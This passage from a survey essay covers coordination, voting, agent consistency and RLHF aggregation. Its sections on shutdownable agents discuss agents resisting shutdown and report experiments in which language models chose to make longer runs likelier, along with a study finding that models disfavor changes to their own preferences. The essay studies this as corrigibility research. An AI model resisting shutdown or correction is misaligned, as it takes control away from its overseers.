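Agents trained by self-play learn move 1 or move 2, and pairs of separately trained agents average 0. Against a partner who picks at random, moves 1 and 2 earn 1/3 on average and move 3 earns 1. A large enough reward for randomness during training therefore makes move 3 the agent's most likely move, and the agent plays only that move after training.

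Forkel and colleagues prove that with a large enough reward for randomness, an idealized version of training always reaches the same strategy, which respects every symmetry of the game. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, their agents coordinated with separately trained copies better than agents from any earlier method did. But the strategy can still be poor, because a very large reward for randomness outweighs the game's own payoffs. This happened in Yokai, another cooperative card game.

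Most of these tests pair agents from a single code base, but real strangers would write their own code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) varied the details of Other-Play to create 11 competent implementations. In the game Yokai, agents scored 4.85 when paired across implementations and 4.89 when paired within one. This is encouraging, but it covers only one game, and one team wrote all the implementations.

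*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that a game's symmetries limit how much Other-Play can gain, and gives agents a signal from outside those symmetries, namely what both are attending to. People likewise use the meaning of labels to coordinate, as when two friends who lose each other in New York both head for a famous landmark. Harsanyi and Selten's theory forbids this, since a landmark's fame is not part of the game's structure.

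### Language models and labels

Language models learn about a game from a description in words, so they can use labels in the same way. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this helps. In its main game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. They each gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. If both know what the light means, using it earns the full 10 points. If they don't, a guess based on the light averages 0 points, while showing the animal guarantees 5.

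Most of the models relied on the light. Gemini 3 Pro matched "on" with the cat and GPT-5.2 matched it with the dog, and each treated its own convention as the natural one in its written reasoning. Changing the lamp to a red or blue light, or translating the description into German, changed how often several models showed the animal, although the payoffs were the same. This violates invariance under renaming. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, almost always made the safe choice in the original version. Results for newer models were mixed, and GPT-5.6 Sol made the safe choice far less often than GPT-5.2.

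Labels did help in a similar game where the models' programs all matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order. The programs scored almost perfectly, whereas an algorithm that ignores labels would have received a lower, safe payoff. But alphabetical order is unreliable because it can change with translation. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

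Hayler and colleagues also told the models, in a short written principle, to avoid any signal that they could replace with an equivalent one. Every model then showed the animal. But the same principle made the models too cautious in games where players could have built a convention during play.

### Playing with a copy

Two copies of one program may find it easier to coordinate, because each can work out what it would do in the other's place, but only if the answer is stable. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it showed Bob the animal in about 5% of games instead of 75%. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob couldn't tell from the light which animal it was.

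Copies also cannot simply choose an asymmetric convention. If two cars run the same software and receive the same information at a narrow bridge, they will both go or both wait unless the software randomizes. Exact copies necessarily follow the same strategy, whereas strangers may reject a recommendation to play symmetrically. Designers can break the symmetry by giving each car its own serial number in advance.

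### Votes under false names

Copies create a different problem when they vote, because anonymity assumes a fixed list of voters, but one person can open many accounts online. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody benefits from casting extra votes, and it satisfies participation if nobody benefits from not voting.

Under these two conditions, votes can have very little effect on the result. Suppose a rule chooses between a park and a library by vote. Under participation, an extra vote for the park cannot lower the park's chance of winning, because its supporter would then do better to stay at home. Under false-name-proofness, an extra vote cannot raise that chance once the park has a supporter, because that supporter would then cast it under a false name. One vote for the park therefore has the same effect as a million, and the same is true of the library. Whenever both have support, the result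 must be the same as with one vote each, which is a coin toss under neutrality.

Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* extends this to any number of options. The most responsive neutral rule draws two options at random, picks one if every vote prefers it to the other, and otherwise tosses a coin between them. With ten options, even one that everybody ranks first wins only a fifth of the time, because it usually isn't drawn.

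*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that, for resolute rules, these two conditions imply anonymity and, if voters can have any preferences, are incompatible with neutrality. A rule biased toward one option can satisfy both conditions. For example, if a town builds a park unless everyone votes for a library, nobody gains by casting extra votes, but a single voter can block the library.

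The obvious remedy is to make extra votes costly. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, point out that the negative results assume extra votes are free. If a second identity costs more than anyone could gain from it, a majority vote is safe from false-name voting. Passport checks achieve this for people, but software agents don't have passports and are easy to copy.

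### When the copies are real

Unlike a fake account, a copy of a conscious program might have interests of its own. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider mass-produced digital minds with much stronger claims to resources and influence than humans have. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one mind having an unusually strong claim with a great many minds having ordinary claims. If every mind gets an equal vote, the single mind gets no extra weight, but the many can outvote everyone else.

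If every copy gets a vote, it is easy to gain influence by making copies. A mind that doubled its copies every day would outnumber a million other voters in 20 days. Defenders of counting each copy can reply that the copies would live separate lives and could suffer separately. Identical twins each get a vote, and parents also create new voters. But parents must wait about 18 years and cannot rely on their children's votes, while someone could copy a finished mind the day before an election and know how it would vote.

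The alternative is to give all the copies of a mind one vote to share. Copying then brings no advantage, but someone has to decide which minds are copies. If the test is exact identity, a copy can evade it by changing one memory, just as near-duplicates on a ballot fall outside the independence of clones axiom. A looser test would merge minds that have lived apart for years and now disagree, and whoever applied it could take votes away from opponents by classing them as copies.

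A more promising compromise is to make new copies wait before they can vote. This makes votes harder to manufacture and gives the copies time to diverge, without requiring anyone to judge how similar they are. But if copies stay loyal to whoever made them, the waiting period only delays the problem.

All these proposals assume we can count minds. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes later proposals by Bostrom and Shulman for adapting the spirit of human rights declarations to a world where the categories behind those declarations may no longer apply. If minds could merge, split and share memories, there might be no definite number of voters. Officials might then allot votes by something easier to count, such as computers or registered owners, but that would let people buy influence by buying hardware or registering companies.

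## Which consistency requirements suit an artificial agent

Designers can to some extent choose which consistency requirements an artificial agent will satisfy, whereas we can only urge people to be consistent. For each requirement, designers need to know what the agent loses without it and what they might gain by leaving it out.

The usual way of training an agent builds in several requirements at once. The agent receives a numerical reward after each step and learns to maximize the expected total. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, any goal can take this form. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) identified exactly which goals can. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history lists everything the agent has observed and done. Such preferences can come from rewards for individual steps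 if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom about shared first steps.

### A shared first step

Let *A* and *B* be two histories, and let *t*·*A* and *t*·*B* be the same histories with the step *t* added at the start. The fifth axiom requires the preference between *t*·*A* and *t*·*B* to be γ(*t*) times as strong as the preference between *A* and *B*. The discount factor γ(*t*) is a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on *t* but not on what follows it.

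Without discounting, γ(*t*) is 1 for every step. Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether a robot delivers a parcel or stands idle. In one of the two cases, the robot must first recharge for an hour, and its designers can choose which. Recharging before the delivery makes the parcel late. The axiom still requires the designers to be indifferent between the two arrangements, because both give a 50% chance of delivering the parcel and a 50% chance of having to recharge. Designers who care about promptness need a discount factor below 1.

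If γ(*t*) is positive, adding *t* to the start of two histories never changes which is better. The utilities *u*(*t*·*h*) and *u*(*h*) then represent the same preferences between lotteries over what follows, so they can differ only in their unit and origin:

*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*).

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward for step *t*. Applying the formula at each step expresses the utility of the whole history as a discounted sum of rewards.

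The first four axioms alone also let us define a reward as the amount the latest step adds to the utility of the whole history. But this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, which an agent may be unable to store.

The theorem also depends on how we compare policies. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better than another if the histories it produces are better from some date onwards, even if the ranking changes many times before then. Abel and Ho consider this a natural choice but not the only one.

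### Goals that depend on the past

Some reasonable goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a building has a north door and a south door, and a guard robot should leave by the one it did not use to enter. Fixed rewards for the two exits cannot produce this behaviour, because the exit with the higher reward would be better whichever door the robot used to enter.

Penalizing risk can have the same effect. Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its designers score it by its average total reward minus three times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance, so it scores 1. The best second choice therefore depends on the first reward.

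A little memory would be enough for both agents. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out how much memory an agent needs when a task has a fixed end. An agent can treat two histories as the same if they end in the same physical situation, are equally good when followed by any given plan, and remain interchangeable after any further step they share. Merging all such histories gives the smallest memory that still allows step-by-step evaluation. The guard robot needs to remember only one door. If no two histories are interchangeable, the agent has to remember its entire history.

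Haskell assumes dynamic consistency throughout, so an agent whose preferences depend on the past can still carry out its plans. The drawbacks of dropping the fifth axiom are therefore that the agent needs memory and the calculations are harder. But designers can then specify goals about a whole course of action, which seems worthwhile when the agent needs little memory.

### Exploitation and complete preferences

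*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) uses ice cream to illustrate preferences that violate completeness. A customer may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. The customer cannot be indifferent in both comparisons, because pistachio cannot be exactly as good as both kinds of mint if one kind is better.

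The standard objection is that others can exploit such an agent. Suppose the customer has mint with chips. A trader offers pistachio in exchange, and then plain mint for the pistachio. The customer has no preference either time, so may accept both trades and end up with plain mint, which is worse than mint with chips. Writers such as Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have used such arguments to suggest that capable agents would notice the danger and make their preferences complete.

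Thornley replies that an agent can instead make a plan and stick to it. An agent that has given up mint with chips then refuses plain mint. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past options affect a choice. Thornley answers that this objection matters little to designers, who need to know only whether they can train an agent to do it. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), also rejects the step from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility.

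These replies refute the claim that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid exploitation, but they make the agent's protection depend on its memory. A language model that starts every conversation afresh could accept the first trade in one conversation and the second in another.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) measures how exploitable some current models are by calculating how much a bettor could be sure of winning from their stated probabilities. It tests three Qwen2.5 models and SmolLM3-3B. The average loss was negligible when the question format stayed the same. But this average included patterns of questions that a model can pass by giving the same confident answer every time, and the losses were concentrated in other patterns. A low average therefore gives little protection against a bettor who can choose the questions.

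### Agents that do not mind being shut down

Designers might want incomplete preferences because an agent with complete ones is likely to care about when people shut it down. Suppose an agent that makes paperclips is exactly indifferent between an early shutdown and a late one. If it could make one more paperclip before the late shutdown, it would have a reason to resist the early one. If it could make one more before the early shutdown, it would have a reason to seek it. The agent has neither reason only when the two options are exactly balanced, and designers cannot count on that.

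Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition he calls "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). For example, an agent might prefer more paperclips to fewer in runs of equal length, but have no preference between a short run and a long one, whatever happens in them. He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

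In practice, neither resisting nor allowing shutdown makes any run length certain, as in Thornley's example, so the agent would not necessarily resist shutdown at random.

| Option | Paperclips in a short run | Paperclips in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent allows it, because doing so yields one more paperclip however long the run lasts. The argument also assumes that an agent with no preference between short and long runs would not give up a paperclip to make a long run more likely, just as someone happy to let a spinning wheel choose their ice cream would not pay to bias the wheel. Even then, the agent is guaranteed to allow shutdown only if resisting is worse for some run length and better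 for none.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares the POST agent to a person who reasons that they should not pay tax because they will be better off having kept their money, whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The tax dodger makes a mistake because they prefer paying and staying free to keeping the money and going to jail. The POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

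But its users may have that preference. In Thorstad's example, an agent in a simple game can press a button to gain three extra steps for collecting coins. A POST agent presses the button half the time, however many coins the extra steps offer. The agent is designed to be indifferent so that people can switch it off, but this indifference is a drawback when they want it to keep itself running. Thornley argues that such agents can still be useful, because they pursue their goals as if they could not affect how long they run.

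Thorstad also doubts that designers need such a drastic remedy. In arguing that the problem is difficult, Thornley assumes that an agent cares only about the consequences of interfering with a shutdown button, not about the interference itself. An agent that respects people's wishes, or treats a shutdown request as evidence of danger, might comply, just as Thorstad's dog drops things it would rather eat. This is a good reason to train agents to have such concerns, but POST is meant as a safeguard in case that training fails.

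In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested a way to train agents to meet this condition. Their method rewards an agent less for choosing a run length that it has already chosen often, so the agent does best by varying the length. They trained two small language models on multiple-choice questions about short and long runs. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose a long run 99.5% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 79% of the time. After training, both chose a long run about half the time on new tasks, and almost always picked the better run of the length they chose.

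The researchers then gave the models 500 questions of a kind not used in training. In each, a model could make a long run more likely. Doing so would raise its expected score but lower its score for every run length, as resisting does in Thornley's example.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before | After | Questions where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice, before | After |
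|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

This is a large change, but Thornley's theory requires a probability of zero. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score for every run length, so it seems to have learned partly to avoid influencing shutdown rather than to weigh the effect on its score. In simple grid games, agents trained with the method collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available for their chosen run length than agents trained in the usual way. That measure ignores the coins they missed by choosing a short run, which was Thorstad's complaint.

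POST does not prevent an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown. A defender of the proposal concedes this in an online reply to a reader, but argues that exact copies of the agent would also satisfy POST and that building a capable agent that doesn't satisfy it would be difficult.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes dropping continuity as well, so that obeying a shutdown instruction can be infinitely more important than the task. The drawback is that such an agent would sacrifice any amount of useful work for the tiniest reduction in the chance of disobeying.

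### Independence and limits on behaviour

As the Allais choices showed, an agent without independence must take dead branches into account or risk abandoning its plans.

Giving up independence might let designers set limits on averages. Suppose a delivery robot should earn as much as possible while using at most one litre of fuel on average. Job A earns $10 and uses one litre, while job B earns $50 and uses two. Staying in the depot earns nothing and uses no fuel. The robot should prefer A to B, because B breaks the limit. But a coin toss between B and the depot uses one litre and earns $25 on average, while a toss between A and the depot earns $5 on average. The robot should therefore prefer the toss that includes B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

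However, a limit on an average is a weak safeguard because the robot can exceed it on some runs if it uses less on others. Designers who care about every run can keep independence and assign a very low utility to any run that exceeds the limit. They can also make an agent cautious about money without violating independence by having its utility rise more slowly as the amount grows. Designers therefore need to drop independence less often than it may seem.

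### Time consistency and later correction

An agent without time consistency can procrastinate forever, like the one in Pitis's example that always plans to start work tomorrow. But designers may need to correct an agent's goals, so they do not want it to keep its present plans no matter what. If an agent ranks future events only by its current goals, it will usually see a change to those goals as a loss.

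In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues studied both issues in language models. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes from a list of 500 they would prefer, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. The researchers then added outcomes in which the model's own preferences would later reverse. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. The researchers note that this does not show the models actively resisting such changes.

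Researchers studying discounting offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely and an exponential curve fitted them poorly, so the model's choices violate stationarity. The hyperbolic curve also fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The researchers did not test time consistency, because they never asked again at a later date.

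### Wording and order

Designers would probably gain nothing from an agent whose choices depend on irrelevant wording or the order of the options. Users could not rely on its advice, and a seller could influence it by listing a product first. The main difficulty is deciding which changes are irrelevant, since wording sometimes carries information.

By some measures, language models are already quite consistent. In Mazeika and colleagues' experiment, the largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked outcomes similarly when the researchers translated the questions, rephrased them or relabelled the options. But consistent preferences can still be bad. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese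 life.

The order of the options mattered in close comparisons, where GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whatever the letters stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when a model has to choose. They support this by showing that a single set of utilities predicted choices much better when they averaged over both orders. This is a plausible account of the model's underlying preferences, but a user who asks only once gets an answer that may depend on the order. That is harmless only if the two options are about equally good for the user.

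Newer models also look consistent in such tests. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting. But the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so consistent answers about preferences are limited evidence of what a model will do.

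In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, to choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The models ranked investments transitively and almost never chose one with both a lower expected return and a higher standard deviation. All were risk-averse, to different degrees.

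The models did worse on invariance. Moving an investment to another position on the list, or adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model favoured an investment. The choice itself usually stayed the same, and changed only when the options were close. The models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so the results may not apply to models that reason before choosing.

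In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for inconsistency that remains after controlling for presentation. They gave seven open models 50 items in each of four tasks, which were choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city and the isotope with the longer half-life. They asked about every pair of items in both orders and in four wordings, with random labels.

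The test is stricter than counting cycles. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If its choices come from one ranking plus random noise, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. All seven models violated this condition more than chance could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

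Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may act as if it held several consistent rankings and drew one of them for each answer. Combining the rankings can produce cycles, as it does among voters. DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had nearly five rankings for the car dilemmas, while one was enough for Gemma 4 31B. However, Gemma 4 31B needed about three for the jokes, and OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five for city populations. Questions about population have correct answers, so several rankings there must reflect systematic errors rather than different values. Some of the moral inconsistency may also reflect systematic errors, but we cannot tell how much from a good statistical fit.

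## Learning one reward from many people

Developers often shape a language model's preferences by asking people to judge its responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a reward function, which gives each response a numerical score. They then train the model to produce high-scoring responses without drifting too far from its original behaviour.

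The usual fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers response *x* to response *y* with probability

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

If two responses have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to pick either. A lead of 1 raises the probability of picking the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The developers choose the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

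This procedure is an aggregation rule whenever annotators disagree, although nobody designed it as a voting system. Suppose 60% of them always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. The fitted reward is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 higher for the short answer, the same as if a single annotator had picked it 60% of the time. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the model's original probability of each response by e^(*kr*) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where *r* is the response's reward and *k* is larger if the developers tolerate more drift from the original model. If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, it gives the short one 60% of the time when *k* is 1 but 98% of the time when *k* is 10, which leaves the minority almost no influence on what the model does.

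### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Let *B*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers *x* to a response drawn at random from the dataset, counting a comparison of *x* with itself as half a win. This is the Borda count expressed as a win rate. With unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses exactly by *B*. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. The fit minimizes

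*L*(*r*) = −E[P(*x* ≻ *y*) log σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))],

where the average is over pairs drawn from the dataset and P is the actual share of annotators who prefer *x*. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

*B*(*x*) = E_z[σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*z*))].

Each response's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of *r*(*x*) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo found this equation in 1929 while working out how to rate tournament players.

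RLHF therefore tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. This seems right for advice on a family quarrel, but it could make poetry bland. Developers can also change the voting rule without noticing. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The fit then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

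### Near-duplicate responses

RLHF inherits the Borda count's sensitivity to copies, and language models produce many paraphrases without anyone intending to influence the result.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines a version of independence of clones for near-duplicates. A learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that, when a response is added within ε of an existing one, the two receive rewards within δ of each other and no existing response's reward changes by more than δ. This is required only when there are enough data for the observed win rates to match the true ones, because with less data a near-duplicate adds useful evidence.

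The standard method fails even for exact copies. In one example, *a* beats *b* in 64% of comparisons, *b* beats *c* in 64%, and *c* beats *a* in 55%.

| Response | Sum of win rates against the others | Sum after adding a copy of *c* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.64 + 0.45 = 1.09 | 0.64 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.54 |
| *b* | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 | 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.64 |
| *c* | 0.55 + 0.36 = 0.91 | 0.55 + 0.36 + 0.50 = 1.41 |

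The copy makes *b* the highest-scoring response because *b* does well against *c*, even though no annotator has changed their mind. Developers can merge exact copies before fitting the scores, but not paraphrases.

Procaccia and colleagues instead give crowded responses less weight. They represent each response as a point in a space of possible responses, and set its weight to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. Suppose the space is a square with responses at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-duplicate of the last response at (0.9, 1), the pair's combined weight rises only to 0.42, and the other two weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24. The resulting scores rank responses by their weighted average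 win rate. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if annotators' rewards change only gradually with distance.

They tested both methods on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated annotators with different interests in food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but after near-duplicates were added to the dataset, descriptions about art did. The weighted method's average rewards barely changed. The researchers designed this case to show the problem, so it isn't evidence of how often near-duplicates distort real reward functions.

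The repair also depends on how distance is measured. "This mushroom is safe to eat" and "this mushroom is not safe to eat" share most of their words, so a measure based on shared words would treat them as near-duplicates. Annotators' rewards would then change sharply over a short distance, and the guarantee would not apply. Whoever chooses the measure also influences how much each kind of answer counts. The same difficulty arises in deciding when two states of the world or two digital minds are really distinct.

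### Reversing a unanimous preference

If every response has its own score, the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies the Pareto condition, as the Borda count does. But a reward function must also score responses that no annotator has seen, so developers use a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a reward, when fitted by Bradley–Terry or many similar methods, can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers.

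Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the counterexample in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. We can describe it with two features, length and politeness, measured from an arbitrary zero. Two-thirds of annotators judge a response by its length plus its politeness, while the rest only want it to be short.

| Response | Length | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 |
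| *c* | 0 | 0 |
| *c*′ | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The majority ranks the first three responses *a*, *b*, *c*, and the minority ranks them in reverse. Everyone prefers *c*′ to *c*. The dataset also contains near-duplicates of *a* and *b*, so all three answers appear equally often.

Annotators split two to one on *a* against *b* and on *b* against *c*, so the best fit makes the two score gaps almost equal. Responses *a* and *b* differ only in length, by one unit, while *b* and *c* differ by one unit in both length and politeness. The gaps can be equal only if politeness has no weight. The fitted reward therefore depends almost entirely on length, and ranks *c*′ below *c*. Annotators unanimously prefer *c*′ to *c*, but this has little effect on the fit because *c* and *c*′ are nearly identical.

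Ranking *c*′ below *c* does little harm by itself, since they hardly differ. But the same weights apply to new responses, so one that was a whole unit shorter and two units politer than *c* would also score lower than *c*, although every annotator would clearly prefer it.

A more flexible reward can still reverse unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width with bounded parameters. However, their example for polynomials of degree *d* uses *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 responses (112 for degree 10), so a more flexible reward needs a larger dataset to fail in this way.

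They also find that a linear reward satisfies the Pareto condition if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, the two responses in each comparison are always equally far apart, and at least two annotators differ. The reward can still go against majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should always follow them, because with two groups of annotators it would have to switch entirely from one group's values to the other's when the first group's share fell below 50%.

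### The cost of enforcing the axioms

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) take the data as given and add a separate correction to each response's score. Suppose three responses have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A linear reward can only rank them in that order or in reverse. We can rank the middle response first by giving the feature a weight of 1 and adding slightly more than 1 to that response's score.

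The researchers look for the smallest total correction that makes the reward follow every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible, omitting some where they form cycles. With *m* responses and a required lead of η in each comparison, the total never has to exceed about η*m*²/4, and in some cases it must be at least half of that. Designers can keep the total small by choosing a tiny η. The main drawback is that corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so a deployed reward has to score new responses using the feature weights alone.

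Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also penalize the feature weights for each preference they would mispredict without the corrections. They tested the resulting weights on data in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each test combined 500 of these ranking exercises, with 2,000 statements and 768 features.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
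|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Smallest total correction | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Correction with a penalty for errors | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The improvement is large, but the researchers measured these rates on the same preferences they used to fit the weights. A linear reward with 768 features can usually produce any ranking of up to 769 responses, so it has a lot of freedom to fit 2,000. Following the axioms on known responses is therefore fairly easy here, but the test does not show whether the weights also work better on new responses.

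### Whose judgments count equally?

RLHF usually pools all comparisons without regard to who made them, so people who make more comparisons have more influence. If Ann makes 1,000 comparisons and Ben makes 100, Ann's preferences have ten times the weight. Swapping their preferences would change the reward, so the rule is not anonymous between them, even though it ignores their identities.

AI systems also affect people who aren't annotators. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat an AI system as a function *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *Pₙ*), where *X* is a request and *Pᵢ* is the stated preference of person or organization *i*. They raise two doubts about requiring anonymity. First, an AI system may affect some people much more than others, and those people may deserve more weight. Second, a system that ignores everyone's preferences satisfies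 anonymity, because swapping preferences never changes its output.

They regard participation, under which nobody benefits from staying silent, as a step towards giving people real influence. But a system that ignores everyone also satisfies this condition. The Pareto condition is more useful because a system that ignores people can violate it. Bachmann and colleagues suggest measuring how often a system violates such conditions, since no complex system will satisfy them perfectly. For instance, testers could compare the system's output with what it produces when it receives no stated preferences. If everyone prefers the output produced without their preferences, collecting their views has made things worse.

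A designer who knows each person's preferences can also protect minorities directly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same features. It shows that a system's effect on everyone's welfare then depends on a single list of numbers, one per feature, and that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of these numbers. The designer can then easily maximize total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. Such a limit can treat everyone alike and still prevent a majority from imposing a heavy loss on a few. But the designer needs records of individual preferences and a common unit for comparing losses.

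### Contests instead of scores

Scores always produce a ranking, even when majority preferences form a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores and trains a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. It looks for the policy π that does best in its least favourable contest with another policy:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random annotator prefers a response from π to one from π′. In practice, a model approaches this policy by competing against versions of itself. For a single prompt with no limit on drift, the result is a maximal lottery over the responses.

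Maximal lotteries satisfy independence of clones, but adding a near-copy of a response can still change the result. If 50.1% of annotators prefer a paraphrase to the original winner, and the paraphrase also beats every other response, it receives all of the original's probability. This is harmless if the two have the same meaning. A more serious drawback is that, in a choice between two responses, the one a permanent minority prefers is never chosen.

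### How much welfare each method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare the methods by the average utility each gives people. They assume utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers *x* to *y* with probability σ(β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))). The larger β is, the more reliably people choose what they like better. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 5 means people may get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

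Some loss is unavoidable, even with unlimited data. Suppose β is 10 and 31.6% of people have a utility of 1 for response *a* and 0 for everything else. The others have a utility of 0 for *a* and 0.1 for every other response. The first group almost always picks *a*, while the second picks the alternative 73% of the time, so *a* wins half of its comparisons, as does every other response. The average utility of *a* is 0.316, compared with 0.068 for each of the others, but if each person makes only one comparison, nothing in the data distinguishes *a* from the rest. A rule choosing among many responses will therefore probably not choose *a*.

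As the second group's utility of 0.1 shrinks towards zero and the group sizes adjust to keep the comparisons even, the ratio between these averages approaches

*D*(β) = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

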